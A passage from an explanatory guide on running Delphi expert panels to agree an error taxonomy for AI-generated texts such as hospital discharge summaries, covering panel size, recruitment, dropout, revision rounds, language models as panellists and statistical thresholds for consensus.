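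Three lay members and three radiologists from the research team graded 60 reports, and the two groups' overall grades agreed almost perfectly (0.87, where 1 is perfect). People from outside the team agreed less. On six pairs of reports, agreement across the attributes was 0.51 among 19 lay participants and 0.65 among 12 radiologists. The drop may be partly due to the change of task, but the team members presumably also knew the rubric better. In a wider test, 80 lay participants matched the grades that the researchers had set in advance only moderately (0.43), and ChatGPT-5 did about as well (0.44).

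Those 80 participants also judged whether each report should be sent out, and their decisions matched the rubric's rule 73.5% of the time. In the other 26.5% of cases, they either misapplied the grades or cared about something the rule does not capture. The 19 people who developed the rubric, including lay people, may have been too few to identify what the rule missed.

Lay panellists may also overlook problems in a text because they don't realise they have misunderstood it. *Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification* (2024) separates how well lay readers understand a text from how well they believe they understand it. A patient who confidently misreads a report may worry too much or too little, and will not report a problem. The researchers therefore asked lay readers questions about the content instead of asking them to rate its simplicity.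 A steering group could ask lay readers similar questions about a few sample texts before the first vote, and add categories for the passages they get wrong.

### How many people

Published advice on panel size is inconsistent and mostly reflects custom. *From Opinions to Outcomes*, a guide for critical care researchers, suggests 10 to 15 people with similar backgrounds and up to 20 if the backgrounds differ. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* allows 10 to 30 for one kind of expert and 30 or more for a mixed panel, sometimes as many as 60 to 90. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* recommends 8 to 23. It cites one resampling study in which answers became stable at 23 participants, but describes this as a single, dated result.

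Suppose 65% of all suitable experts would accept a category, so it should fail a 75% threshold. A panel of 12 drawn at random from these experts would still pass it 35% of the time, and a panel of 40 would pass it 12% of the time. A small panel can also reject a category that more than 75% of suitable experts would accept.

In *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019) examined 31 Delphi studies that chose outcomes for clinical research and found lower second-round response rates where panels were larger or lists were longer. In the four-panel experiment, however, members of the larger panels were more likely to feel that people had debated one another's views.

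Enlarging a panel does not correct a bias its members share. Forty pharmacists from one hospital will give a very stable answer, but it will reflect the views of that hospital. For discharge summaries, a reasonable starting panel would be ten hospital doctors, ten family doctors and ten pharmacists, plus ten patients if patients will read the text.

### Recruitment and interests

Organisers usually recruit a panel by inviting people they know, asking those people for further names, or advertising. They rarely draw one at random. Khodyakov and colleagues used their own networks and nominations to contact 259 people, of whom 119 agreed to take part. *Why and how to engage expert stakeholders in ontology development* describes a project to build ontologies, which are formal classifications of the terms in a field. For each ontology, the researchers emailed around 100 experts, and between 23.5%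 and 64% agreed to give feedback.

Asking for nominations reaches more potential experts, though people tend to name colleagues who think as they do. *A Latin American, Portuguese and Spanish consensus on a core communication curriculum* used nominations to find 104 potential experts and selected 51. The organisers argue that this method should have reduced the bias of choosing experts directly, but acknowledge that other people might have reached a different consensus.

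Written eligibility criteria make the choice easier to defend. *From Opinions to Outcomes* mentions years of clinical experience, publications and membership of professional societies. Publications are a poor criterion for an error taxonomy, because they favour academics over the family doctor who reads 20 discharge summaries a day. The number of such texts a person reads or writes would be a better criterion. The steering group should also report how it found people and how many refused. Organisers often omit these details, and five of the 12 online panels in the review mentioned above did not describe recruitment.

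Panellists may gain or lose by the result. Someone who works for a company that sells summarising software has a reason to prefer a narrow definition of "fabricated content", and someone who works for a firm that sells error-checking tools might welcome a long list of errors. Insiders also know things that nobody else does. *The design and development of an experience measure* describes a questionnaire about an online mental health forum, for which most of the experts came from the service that runs the forum and one came from a university. The experts from the service had long experience of supporting its users, but a panel like this might overlook complaints that reflect badly on their employer.

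Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few developers on any panel. Declaring interests lets readers judge for themselves. Khodyakov and colleagues, for example, disclosed that two of them had developed the online system they were testing. A declaration doesn't change the vote, so the steering group can also recount the vote without the panellists who declared an interest and report any category whose status changes.

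### Whether the organisers may vote

Organisers who vote on the panel are judging their own work, because they write the definitions, read every comment and decide what to revise. Suppose 11 of 16 outside panellists accept a category. That is 69%, which falls short of a 75% threshold. If four organisers also vote, all for their own draft, the count becomes 15 of 20 and the category passes. Still, organisers often know the subject as well as anyone on the panel, and in a small field it may be hard to find enough panellists without them.

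Organisers still have influence even if they do not vote. The two researchers who checked the AI's revisions in the RNA study were not panellists, but they had helped to develop the statements. Nasa and colleagues warn that a steering group's existing views can affect how it frames, revises and retains items, and recommend an independent methodologist and fixed rules for changing items. It is safest for organisers not to vote. If they must, they should publish the result with and without their votes.

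### When panellists drop out

A panel that starts out balanced can become unbalanced as members drop out. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, so that the final round overstates agreement. Suppose 14 of 20 panellists (70%) vote to include a category, and it fails. Two of the six opponents leave before the second round. Everyone else votes as before, but the category now passes with 14 of 18 votes (78%). The panel lost only 10% of its members, well within the 20% loss that *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a protocol for an intensive care study, describes as generally acceptable.

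One group can also shrink much more than another. In *Developing the Resident Measure of Safety in Care Homes (RMOS)*, the number of residents and carers fell from 19 to 9 between the first two rounds, while the number of researchers and policy makers fell from 9 to 8. The organisers attributed the loss of residents and carers to the pandemic and the nature of the group. By contrast, *A Core Outcome Set for Family-Centered Care in Neonatal Intensive Care Settings* lost 28.6% of its parents and former patients over three rounds, and the same share of its professionals.

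Researchers check for this bias in several ways, some of them weak. In *Perceptions of mental health stigma toward diagnostic labels*, 26 of 48 participants reached the last round. The researchers found no significant difference in sex, age or education between those who stayed and those who left, but the two groups could still have held different opinions. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* compared the first-round ratings themselves and also found no significant difference. However, it corrected for many comparisons and required p < 0.001, so it would have detected only a large difference. The pharmacogenetic guideline's organisers more simply plotted each participant's average first-round score and looked at whether those who left had scored differently from others in their stakeholder group, though an average can hide a disagreement over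 one category.

Most ways to keep panellists from dropping out are ordinary courtesies. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation* lists personal invitations from someone the panellist knows, reminders on days 7 and 12, an honest estimate of the time each round takes, and no second vote on items already agreed. *The COMET Handbook* adds that holidays and a long first questionnaire can increase dropout.

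Some organisers invite only people who have already replied to a preliminary invitation, which keeps participation up but may select the most enthusiastic. The protocol *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* instead invites the whole original panel to round two, including those who missed round one. Its organisers will check whether the chosen items would change if they counted only the people who answered particular rounds.

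A taxonomy project can make a similar check by adding the last votes of panelists who dropped out back into the final count. In the example above, this gives 14 of 20 again, and the category fails. The check works only if the definition stayed the same between rounds, since someone who voted against the old wording might accept the new one.

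## Running the rounds

Suppose the steering group has a draft list of 20 categories for discharge summaries like Mrs A's, and a panel of ten hospital doctors, ten family doctors and ten pharmacists. The group needs to find out which categories the panel wants and whether the panellists interpret them the same way.

### What to ask about each category

When experts are asked how important each category is, they tend to call everything important. In *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI*, Valdivia and Burelli (2025) asked ten narrative designers and other game developers to rate 23 qualities of AI-written game stories, such as coherence and surprise, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (critically important). The list came from a published review. No quality had a median below 3, and 18 of the 23 had medians of 3.5 or more. Valdivia and Burelli reasonably conclude that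 the list is relevant, but importance ratings can't help shorten a list when no item is rated unimportant.

The ratings did not reveal overlap either. Grammaticality and fluency both had a median of 5, although the definition of fluency already includes correct grammar. The wording of the question also affected the results. Freedom from toxic content had a median importance of only 3, but when the experts judged how the presence or absence of each quality would affect players, it came out as a must-have, meaning that players would resent its absence.

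The comments were more useful than the scores. They included two qualities missing from the list, a distinctive narrative voice and a fit with the genre. One example of a poor fit was a detective story written for someone who had asked for fantasy. That kind of mismatch could easily become an error category, though the study covers only quality criteria. The paper reports one round, with a second to follow.

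For an error taxonomy, the questionnaire should ask more specific questions about each category:

1. Should reviewers count this as an error in a discharge summary?
2. Which of these sample passages belong to it?
3. Is the definition clear enough to apply?
4. Does it overlap with another category, and if so, which?

Each passage needs the matching part of the hospital record beside it, and panellists need a "can't tell" option and a box for comments. The passages come before the question about clarity because people find out whether a definition is clear by trying to use it.

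With five passages for each of 20 categories, panellists would have to judge 100 passages and give 60 other answers. At 20 seconds an answer, that would take about 53 minutes. The steering group can save time by showing about 30 passages once each and asking which category fits, if any. This also exposes overlapping categories, because panellists will disagree about which of two categories fits some passages.

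### One category over three rounds

The following example traces a category called "unsupported addition" through three rounds. The votes and comments are invented, and all 30 panellists conveniently answer every time. In the first round they see this definition:

> The summary contains information that is not in the hospital record.

Twenty-eight of the 30 panellists want reviewers to count this category as an error, and 26 find its definition clear. The steering group would have accepted the category if it had asked only these two questions. The table shows how many panellists put each sample passage in the category.

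| Passage in the summary | What the record shows | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A repeat chest X-ray showed that the infection had cleared." | No repeat X-ray | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| "Apixaban 5 mg once daily" | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| "Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin." | Amoxicillin, with no explanation | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| "She improved on antibiotics." | Temperature and oxygen level returned to normal, but nobody wrote that she improved | 13 | 14 | 4 |
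| "Please repeat the chest X-ray in six weeks." | Nobody asked for this | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| "Her daughter will give her the tablets." | She lives with her daughter | – | – | 27 |

When the panellists voted on the definition, most of them probably had something like the invented X-ray in mind, and they agree about that case. But the definition leaves open what "information" covers and what counts as being "in" the record. Each panellist can settle those points privately and still find the wording clear. To judge a sample passage, they have to choose an interpretation, and their choices show the steering group where their readings differ.

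A category's definition can conflict with its own examples. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* defines hallucination only as content that the sources do not support, but its examples include recommendations that conflict with established guidelines. If a hospital doctor recommends an outdated treatment and the AI copies it faithfully, the passage is a hallucination according to the example but not the definition. A panel could unanimously approve the category without noticing this conflict.

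Three comments explain most of the split in the first round. A pharmacist writes that "once daily" isn't in the record either, so the wrong dose must be an addition. A family doctor asks why a true statement about penicillin is an unsupported one. A hospital doctor points out that any summary draws conclusions, and that anyone who read Mrs A's charts would say she had improved. The steering group rewrites the definition:

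> The summary states a fact about the patient or her care that the hospital record does not support. This category excludes details that the record gives differently, which go under categories such as "wrong medication detail". It also excludes general medical knowledge, which goes under "unnecessary content" if the reader does not need it.

This settles the dose and the penicillin. The panel remains divided on "She improved on antibiotics", and a comment shows why: "Does 'support' mean that somebody wrote it down, or that I could work it out?" The request for another X-ray also still divides them. One family doctor argues that it is advice, not a fact about the patient, and sensible advice after pneumonia at 71. Another replies that she would assume the hospital had asked for it. The third version deals with both points:

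> The summary states something about the patient's condition or care, including advice on follow-up, that is not in the hospital record and does not follow from it. A statement follows from the record if a clinician could conclude it from the record alone, without assuming any further event or decision. An invented test and its result count as one error. The earlier exclusions still apply.

By the third round, panellists have seen how the group voted on the old passages and may simply remember the popular answer. The steering group therefore adds the passage about Mrs A's daughter, which is new to them. Twenty-seven panellists put it in the category, so the rule seems to work on new text. Five family doctors still think the advice about the X-ray should not count, and the steering group records their objection.

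### From comments to new wording

Between rounds, each panellist should receive their own answers, the group's votes on every question and passage, and the comments without names. They should also see the old and new definitions side by side, with the reason for each change. Votes by profession are worth including. For example, if eight of the 13 panellists who called "She improved" an addition in the first round were pharmacists, that would suggest that the professions read records differently. Any summary of votes can push people to conform, which is another reason to show the arguments.

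To code the comments, two members of the steering group separately note what each comment asks for, such as a narrower scope, a clearer word or a new category. They then compare notes. The number of comments on a point is a poor guide to its importance, because a single pharmacist can find a flaw that 29 people missed. The two coders then read the comments together with the votes:

| Pattern in the answers | Usual decision |
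|---|---|
| Most panellists want the category but divide over the passages | Reword the definition |
| The comments describe two different mistakes | Split the category |
| Panellists put the same passages in two categories | Merge them or write a boundary rule |
| Panellists apply the definition alike, and most don't want to count the mistake | Drop the category |

The steering group should decide only how to word the next draft and let the panel decide what counts as an error. A language model can help with the drafting if people check the result, as in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*.

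### A scale for counselling chatbots

Bolpagni and Gabrielli (2025), in *Development of A Comprehensive Evaluation Scale for LLM-Powered Counseling Chatbots*, ran a full two-round e-Delphi, which is a Delphi process conducted online. They wanted a questionnaire that users of a counselling chatbot could fill in, so the product is again a set of quality criteria. They invited 22 experts and 16 took part, all based in Italy. Five worked in psychology, five in AI, three in human-computer interaction and three in digital therapeutics.

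The two researchers drafted 18 items, two for each of nine dimensions such as trust and emotional support. They kept the draft short to avoid steering the panel. Panellists rated each item's relevance and priority and commented on its wording. In the second round, they saw a summary of the ratings and comments, rated and ranked the revised items, and flagged any that seemed redundant.

After the first round, Bolpagni and Gabrielli dropped six items, split five and added 17, which brought the total to 34. (They report 12 additions, but their appendix lists 17, and only 17 gives a total of 34.) They also replaced the dimension for ease of use with one for the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. After the second round they dropped seven more items, leaving a final scale of 27 items in nine dimensions.

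Some items received low votes because of their wording. Only 69% of the panel found it relevant whether the chatbot's language was "natural and appropriate for the context", which was below the cut-off. One panellist suggested asking about the two properties separately, and each received 87% in the second round. The researchers would have lost both if they had automatically dropped every item below the cut-off.

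The appendix to the journal version, *Development of a Comprehensive Evaluation Scale for LLM-Powered Counseling Chatbots*, lists the votes on every item. Five items in the second-round list named a fault (incorrect, incomplete, confusing, irrelevant and superfluous content), and only "irrelevant" was kept. The item on incomplete information received 73%, which matches 11 votes out of 15, so one more vote would have kept it in. The items on incorrect and confusing content passed the vote on relevance, but the researchers removed them as redundant because other items already covered accuracy and clarity.

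That makes sense for a scale, which shouldn't ask users the same thing twice. In an error taxonomy, it would remove the categories that reviewers need most. Superfluous content scored lowest, with only 53% of the panel finding it relevant. The scientists who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues read real answers, and they found that tangential background could hide the main error and make an answer harder to check. The two groups judged different systems, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the suspicion that some faults seem minor to people until they have to read a text that contains them.

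The rule for redundancy was also questionable. Bolpagni and Gabrielli found no established guideline, so they decided to remove items with more flags than the third quartile, the level that three-quarters of the items do not exceed. This rule compares items only with one another, so it can remove the most-flagged items even if few panellists flagged them. They also applied it unevenly, removing the item on incorrect information but keeping one on memory, though each had four flags. Removing the memory item would have left only two on that dimension, and a panellist had asked for at least three per dimension.

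The researchers who wrote the items also coded the comments, separately at first, and revised the items. For example, one panellist proposed adding privacy, but others suggested that it belonged in a separate evaluation, and the researchers left it out without a vote by the whole panel.

Finally, 49 people used a chatbot for one session of a World Health Organization programme on stress and then filled in the scale. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to related items correlate, was 0.94 for the whole scale, where 1 is the maximum. Bolpagni and Gabrielli report that eight of the nine dimensions passed the usual minimum of 0.70, but their table shows six. The clarity and relevance dimension had the lowest alpha, at 0.47. It contains the only remaining item that describes a fault, and the researchers suspect that item's reversed wording confused people.

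The memory dimension passed with 0.78, although all three of its items ask about earlier conversations and the users had talked to the chatbot only once. They must have been guessing or answering from a general impression of the chatbot. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that people observed what they were rating.

### No published example for an error taxonomy

No multi-round Delphi process appears to have produced an error taxonomy for AI-generated text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues came closest, but their scientists never voted on the categories. The "consensus" in the title of Huidrom and Belz's paper refers to the overlap between published schemes.

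*Friend or Foe?* (2023) used a two-round Delphi process to study how language models might affect science. Its experts named weaknesses of ChatGPT, including incorrect statements (especially about references and people's lives), outdated content and vagueness. A steering group could turn some of these weaknesses into error categories. Others, such as a lack of transparency about the data behind an answer, are properties of the system, so reviewers could not mark them in a passage.

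The gap may come from a division between fields. Language technology researchers usually build error taxonomies by labelling text and measuring how well the labels agree, while medical researchers who organise Delphi panels tend to want a checklist or rating scale. Whatever the reason, advice on running a Delphi process for error categories, including the three-round example above, is based on panels that voted on other things.

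### When to stop

Organisers can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the panel agrees, or when its answers stop changing.

If the number of rounds is fixed, panellists know how much work they are taking on, but the last revision may go untested. After their second and final round, Bolpagni and Gabrielli changed an item about satisfaction with the chatbot's "effectiveness" into one about the "support" it provides. The panel had no chance to vote on this change, which matters because a user could feel well supported by a chatbot that does not reduce their stress.

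Stopping at agreement saves effort, but the agreement may be shallow. "Unsupported addition" would have passed in the first round on the vote to include it. *PSI-Delphi*, a 2025 technical report by Khan and Prithula on Delphi panels made up of language models, requires at least two rounds even if the scores already match, because matching scores can hide different reasons. If organisers can stop whenever an item passes, every round also gives it another chance, and a tired panel may eventually let it through.

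Stability means that answers barely change from one round to the next, whether or not the panel agrees. Valdivia and Burelli describe this as the typical point to stop. Stopping there allows a panel to finish divided, which is more honest than continuing until the minority gives in. But stability is informative only if the wording stayed the same. The vote on "She improved on antibiotics" went from 13 to 14 between the first two rounds, which could have been mistaken for a settled disagreement. The definition had changed between those rounds, however, and one more revision resolved most of the disagreement.

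Totals can also hide how many panellists changed their minds. A vote would go from 13 to 14 if one person switched, but also if 27 people did, 13 in one direction and 14 in the other. The steering group should therefore compare each panellist's answers between rounds.

For an error taxonomy, three planned rounds seem a reasonable compromise, with a short fourth round for any category whose meaning changes after the third. Panellists should vote on the final wording of every definition and test it on some sample passages. Categories with strong early support can be dropped from the questionnaire, but panellists should still be able to see and reopen them, because changing one category can affect another. For example, when the steering group excluded wrong doses from "unsupported addition", it also broadened "wrong medication detail".

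### Language models as panellists

Three rounds with 30 busy clinicians can take months, so some researchers have tried language models as panellists.

In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had forecast the role of AI in pathology by 2030. The experts had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions (78%). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 answered each question five times at each of three temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies. At every temperature, all three models reached consensus on more questions than the experts did.

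The consensus was among five runs of the same model, which makes the result less impressive. At the lowest temperature, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so agreement between runs is almost guaranteed. The models' answers were closer to the human experts' at higher temperatures, when the runs varied more. Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are not independent expert opinions, although their statistical tests treat each run as an independent rating.

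Under a standard formula, if the correlation between any two of *n* ratings is *r*, their average carries as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ratings. With illustrative correlations of 0.9 between model runs and 0.1 between people, five runs are worth about 1.1 independent ratings and thirty people about 7.7. The researchers collected their data in 2024, and current models are far more capable, but running one model five times still gives five samples from one source.

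Speed and Metwally compared a model with people more directly in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025). In their first test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from six published expert statements on subjects such as concussion and back pain. They report that it fully matched the experts on 38 of 40 points, though their discussion section gives 84% of 32 points. They told the model to use only sources from before each statement, but that instruction can't remove what the model learned in training, which may have included the published answers.

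In their second test, Speed and Metwally put 20 questions about insomnia to Gemini and to six sleep specialists recruited for the study. Gemini took the same side as most of the specialists on 19. The exception was a newer class of sleeping pills, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists were divided and worried about the lack of long-term data. The reasons differed more than the ratings. The specialists considered their own experience, what was feasible in practice and how treatment changes over time, and Gemini used none of these. Speed and Metwally propose such a model as an aid to a small expert panel, not a substitute for one. They used only single rounds, so they did not test how a model responds to feedback.

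Khan and Prithula tested feedback with no human panellists. Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 scored how much protection six things, including students, truthful knowledge and schools as institutions, deserve when governments regulate AI in education. The models' scores agreed closely in the first round and almost completely in the second, after each model received the others' scores and reasons. The reasons one model gave for a score included that it matched the group's average.

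The tables in the report suggest that this feedback was wrong. In one model's second-round notes, its first-round scores differ from the recorded ones for five of the six items. For institutions, the notes give 7 and the table gives 5. The model's first-round reasons also appear beside the wrong items, in a pattern that fits its notes. The researchers seem to have entered its scores in the wrong columns and sent all three models incorrect averages. The models converged anyway, and the model with the misplaced scores moved to the incorrect average of 5.5 for institutions.

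Khan and Prithula recommend synthetic panels only for early exploration, with human experts checking the result. In work on an error taxonomy, the models on the panel would also be judging mistakes made by similar systems. A model may invent a repeat X-ray because summaries of pneumonia often mention one. Another model trained on similar text may rate the sentence as plausible and so fail to propose a category for the error. Three models may agree that a kind of mistake is rare or harmless because they share the weakness that causes it. Models also have no experience of receiving a discharge summary and having to work out whom to call.

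A panel of models can also have outdated information about AI errors. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, whose training data was about 15 months old, to forecast the development of generative AI. A panel's training data may similarly cover the typical mistakes of earlier models better than those of the system a hospital is about to buy. Web search would help only with mistakes that someone has already written about.

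Before the first round, the steering group could still give several models the draft definitions and sample passages to see where their labels differ. If two models apply "not in the hospital record" differently, two doctors may well do the same, and the definition needs revising. If the models all agree, the group has learned very little and should still send the passages to the panel.

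## Setting the threshold for agreement

After the vote, the steering group needs a rule for deciding which categories the panel has agreed on, and there are many to choose from. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, a review of earlier reviews, cites one set of 100 Delphi studies that used 11 different statistical definitions of consensus.

Suppose 20 panellists rate the statement "Reviewers should count an omitted follow-up finding as an error" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

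| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Most of the panel wants the category, but four people don't. The next table applies the common rules to this vote, where *N* is the number of voters.

| Rule | Formula | This vote | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | ratings of 4 or 5 / *N* | 75% | at least 75% | Pass |
| Percentage agreement, stricter | the same | 75% | at least 80% | Fail |
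| Cap on disagreement | ratings of 1 or 2 / *N* | 20% | at most 10% | Fail |
| Median | middle rating | 4 | at least 4 | Pass |
| Interquartile range | upper quartile − lower quartile | 1.5 | at most 1 | Fail |
| Mean | sum of ratings / *N* | 3.85 | at least 4.0 | Fail |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation / mean | 0.38 | below 0.25 | Fail |
| Content validity ratio (CVR) | (*Ne* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2) | 0.50 | at least 0.50 | Pass |
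| Item content validity index (I-CVI) | "relevant" ratings / *N* | 0.75 | at least 0.78 | Fail |
| I-CVI corrected for chance | (I-CVI − *pc*) / (1 − *pc*) | 0.746 | above 0.74 | Pass |

The last three rules normally use their own scales. The table assumes that the 15 people who gave a 4 or 5 would also have called the category essential and relevant.

### Percentage agreement

Most organisers measure agreement by the percentage of panellists in favour. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined 287 studies and found that 81% used percentage agreement. The most common cut-offs were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49), but they ranged from 40% to 100%.

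These thresholds are mostly set by convention. Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, required 80% of their panel to agree with each recommendation because other researchers commonly use 70% to 80%. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a protocol for a Delphi study of Norwegian nursing staff, gives much the same reason for its 80% threshold. Neither team worked out the consequences of accepting a bad item or losing a good one.

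The percentage also depends on which ratings the steering group counts as agreement. If only a 5 counted, agreement in the example would drop from 75% to 45%. Schifano and Niederberger could not tell which ratings counted in 35 of the 287 studies. They also describe an experiment that compared scales of three, five and nine points, all with a 75% cut-off. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, although the number of points that counted as agreement also differed between the scales.

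The result also depends on whether "can't tell" responses count in the denominator. Suppose the panellists who gave the 2 and the 3 had ticked "can't tell" instead. If the steering group excludes those two responses, the category has 15 of 18 votes (83%) and passes at 80%. If it includes them, the category still has 15 of 20 (75%) and fails.

In a small panel, rounding up to a whole number of votes can raise the effective threshold. A 75% threshold requires 9 votes from a panel of 12. If one panellist drops out, 75% of 11 is 8.25, so a category still needs 9 votes, which is now 82% of the panel.

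Some organisers add a cap on disagreement. For *Determining the Contextual Factors in a Decision‐Making Framework*, Bletsoe, Whitehead and colleagues (2025) asked rugby league coaches, players, analysts and researchers to agree on terms for describing what happens around a player with the ball. The panel voted on each term's definition and possible values, which makes the study closer to building a taxonomy than most Delphi studies are. An item passed if at least 80% agreed and no more than 10% disagreed. With 18 panellists in the first round, two opponents could block an item that the other 16 supported.

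A cap distinguishes opposition from indifference. If the five panellists in the example who did not agree had all given a 3, the category would have met the cap easily. This distinction is useful for an error taxonomy because someone who strongly objects to a category may have noticed a flaw in its definition. But a tight cap in a small panel lets two people veto a category, so when the cap is exceeded, it seems better to read their comments than to drop the category.

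### Medians, means and spread

The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order. Luo, Tham and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Medical Research (GAMER)*, based their rule on it. Their project produced a checklist of what researchers should report when they use generative AI, so its items are not error categories. Panellists rated each item from 1 to 7:

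| Median rating | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Exclude |
| 4 or 5, or higher with substantial comments | Discuss and vote again, or take to a meeting |
| 6 or 7 without substantial comments | Include |

The middle band is a good idea because it sends doubtful items back for more work. Because the rule also refers to comments, one well-argued objection can hold up a popular item. But the rule does not define "substantial", which leaves the organisers a lot of discretion. It also does not cover a median of 5.5, which can occur when the number of voters is even.

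A median reflects little of how the minority voted. The GAMER panel had 44 members. If 23 rated an item 6 and the other 21 rated it 1, the median would be 6 and the item could go straight into the checklist, as long as the 21 opponents wrote no substantial comments.

Adding a median requirement to a percentage threshold does not necessarily make the threshold stricter. The Norwegian protocol requires at least 80% of panellists to give a 4 or 5 and also requires a median of at least 4. The second condition is redundant, because if 80% of the ratings are 4 or higher, the median must be too.

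The interquartile range adds a measure of spread, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the ratings. A small value means that those ratings are close together. It does not show whether the panel likes the item, since 20 ratings of 1 also have an interquartile range of 0. The value also depends on the software, because statistical packages place quartiles slightly differently. For the example, they give values from 1.25 to 2, all above the cut-off of 1.

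Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round surveys to see how far measures of consensus depend on survey design. When the number of experts varied from 6 to 50, the interquartile range changed more than any other measure, by up to about 3.6 points on a ten-point scale. It was the least sensitive to conformity, meaning how readily experts moved towards the group. The share of experts who chose the most popular cluster of neighbouring ratings, which resembles percentage agreement, depended less on panel size and more on conformity. The simulated experts gave random answers in the first round, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real panels. Still, comparing interquartile ranges from panels of very different sizes could mislead a team.

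The mean is usually used together with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A higher-rated item therefore gets a lower coefficient than a lower-rated item with the same spread. The coefficient also depends on the direction of the scale. If 1 had meant "strongly agree" in the example, the same opinions would have given a mean of 2.15 and a coefficient of 0.68 instead of 0.38.

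A team in China used this pair of measures to develop an index of quality criteria for health chatbots, published in 2026. Its panel of 16 experts rated 44 indicators for importance, feasibility and sensitivity, meaning how much an indicator affects the result of an assessment. To pass, an indicator needed a mean of at least 3.50 and a coefficient of variation below 0.25. In the first round every indicator passed on the mean, but six failed on the variation in their feasibility ratings. The organisers kept those six for the second round and removed seven others, all of which had met both conditions.

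The team had reasons for not relying on the cut-offs alone, such as overlap between indicators, and had said beforehand that comments and discussion would count as well as scores. But it removed one indicator, the relevance of the chatbot's questions, for "poor feasibility" even though its mean feasibility score was 4.19, and kept another, on ethics and safety, that scored 3.81. The cut-offs alone would therefore mislead a reader about how the team chose its list.

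### Content validity

Content validity is the degree to which a set of items covers what it should and nothing irrelevant. Medical studies often use two measures with this name, and both are percentages in another form.

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio (CVR) in 1975. Panellists rate each item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The ratio is 0 when exactly half of them choose "essential", 1 when all do and −1 when none do, so a CVR of 0.50 means that 75% chose it. "Essential" is a demanding standard, though. If only the nine panellists who gave a 5 in the example had chosen it, the ratio would have been −0.10.

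Lawshe also published minimum values that depend on panel size. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, recalculated them exactly. For each panel size, they found the smallest number of "essential" votes that a panel would reach no more than 5% of the time if every panellist voted by tossing a coin.

| Panellists | "Essential" votes needed | Share | CVR |
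|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 12 | 10 | 83% | 0.67 |
| 13 | 10 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 14 | 11 | 79% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.30 |

Adding a panellist can make the rule easier or harder to meet, as the rows for 12, 13 and 14 show. Ayre and Scally also warn against a revised table from 2012, whose cut-offs are too low because its creators left out a standard correction.

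Reaching the minimum means only that an item's votes are unlikely to be the result of chance. In a panel of 40, an item can reach it with 14 people against. A steering group that wants broad support has to set a higher threshold.

For the item content validity index, panellists rate relevance from 1 to 4, and the index is the share who give a 3 or 4. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) points out that this share makes no allowance for chance agreement, and converts it into a modified kappa statistic. (Cohen's kappa, which compares the labels that two annotators give to the same texts, is a different measure.) *The home medication review (HMR) checklist* gives the formulas, where *A* is the number of panellists who find the item relevant:

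*pc* = *N*! / (*A*! (*N* − *A*)!) × 0.5^*N*

*k\** = (I-CVI − *pc*) / (1 − *pc*)

Here *pc* is the probability that exactly *A* of *N* coin tosses come up heads. The correction is useful for very small panels but makes little difference to larger ones. With two of three panellists in favour, *pc* is 0.375 and the index drops from 0.67 to 0.47. With 15 of 20 in favour, *pc* is about 0.015 and the index drops only from 0.75 to 0.746.

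The usual labels for *k\** are more of a problem. Values above 0.74 count as "excellent", so the category in the example is rated excellent even though it fails the common I-CVI cut-off of 0.78. Experts are also more likely to call everything relevant, as the game designers in Valdivia and Burelli's study did, than to answer at random, and correcting for random answers does not remove that tendency.

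Neither measure shows whether the list is complete. Panellists could give every category the highest rating even if the list has no category for invented tests. The only protection is to ask them what is missing.

### Agreement about the order

All the rules so far judge one item at a time. Kendall's W shows whether panellists put a set of items in the same order. If *m* panellists rank *n* items, the steering group adds up the ranks each item receives and calculates *S*, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Without tied ranks,

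W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every item has the same total. Suppose three panellists rank three categories by importance. Two of them put wrong doses first, omissions second and invented tests third, and the other swaps the first two. The totals are 4, 5 and 9, and their average is 6. *S* is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and W is 168/216, or 0.78.

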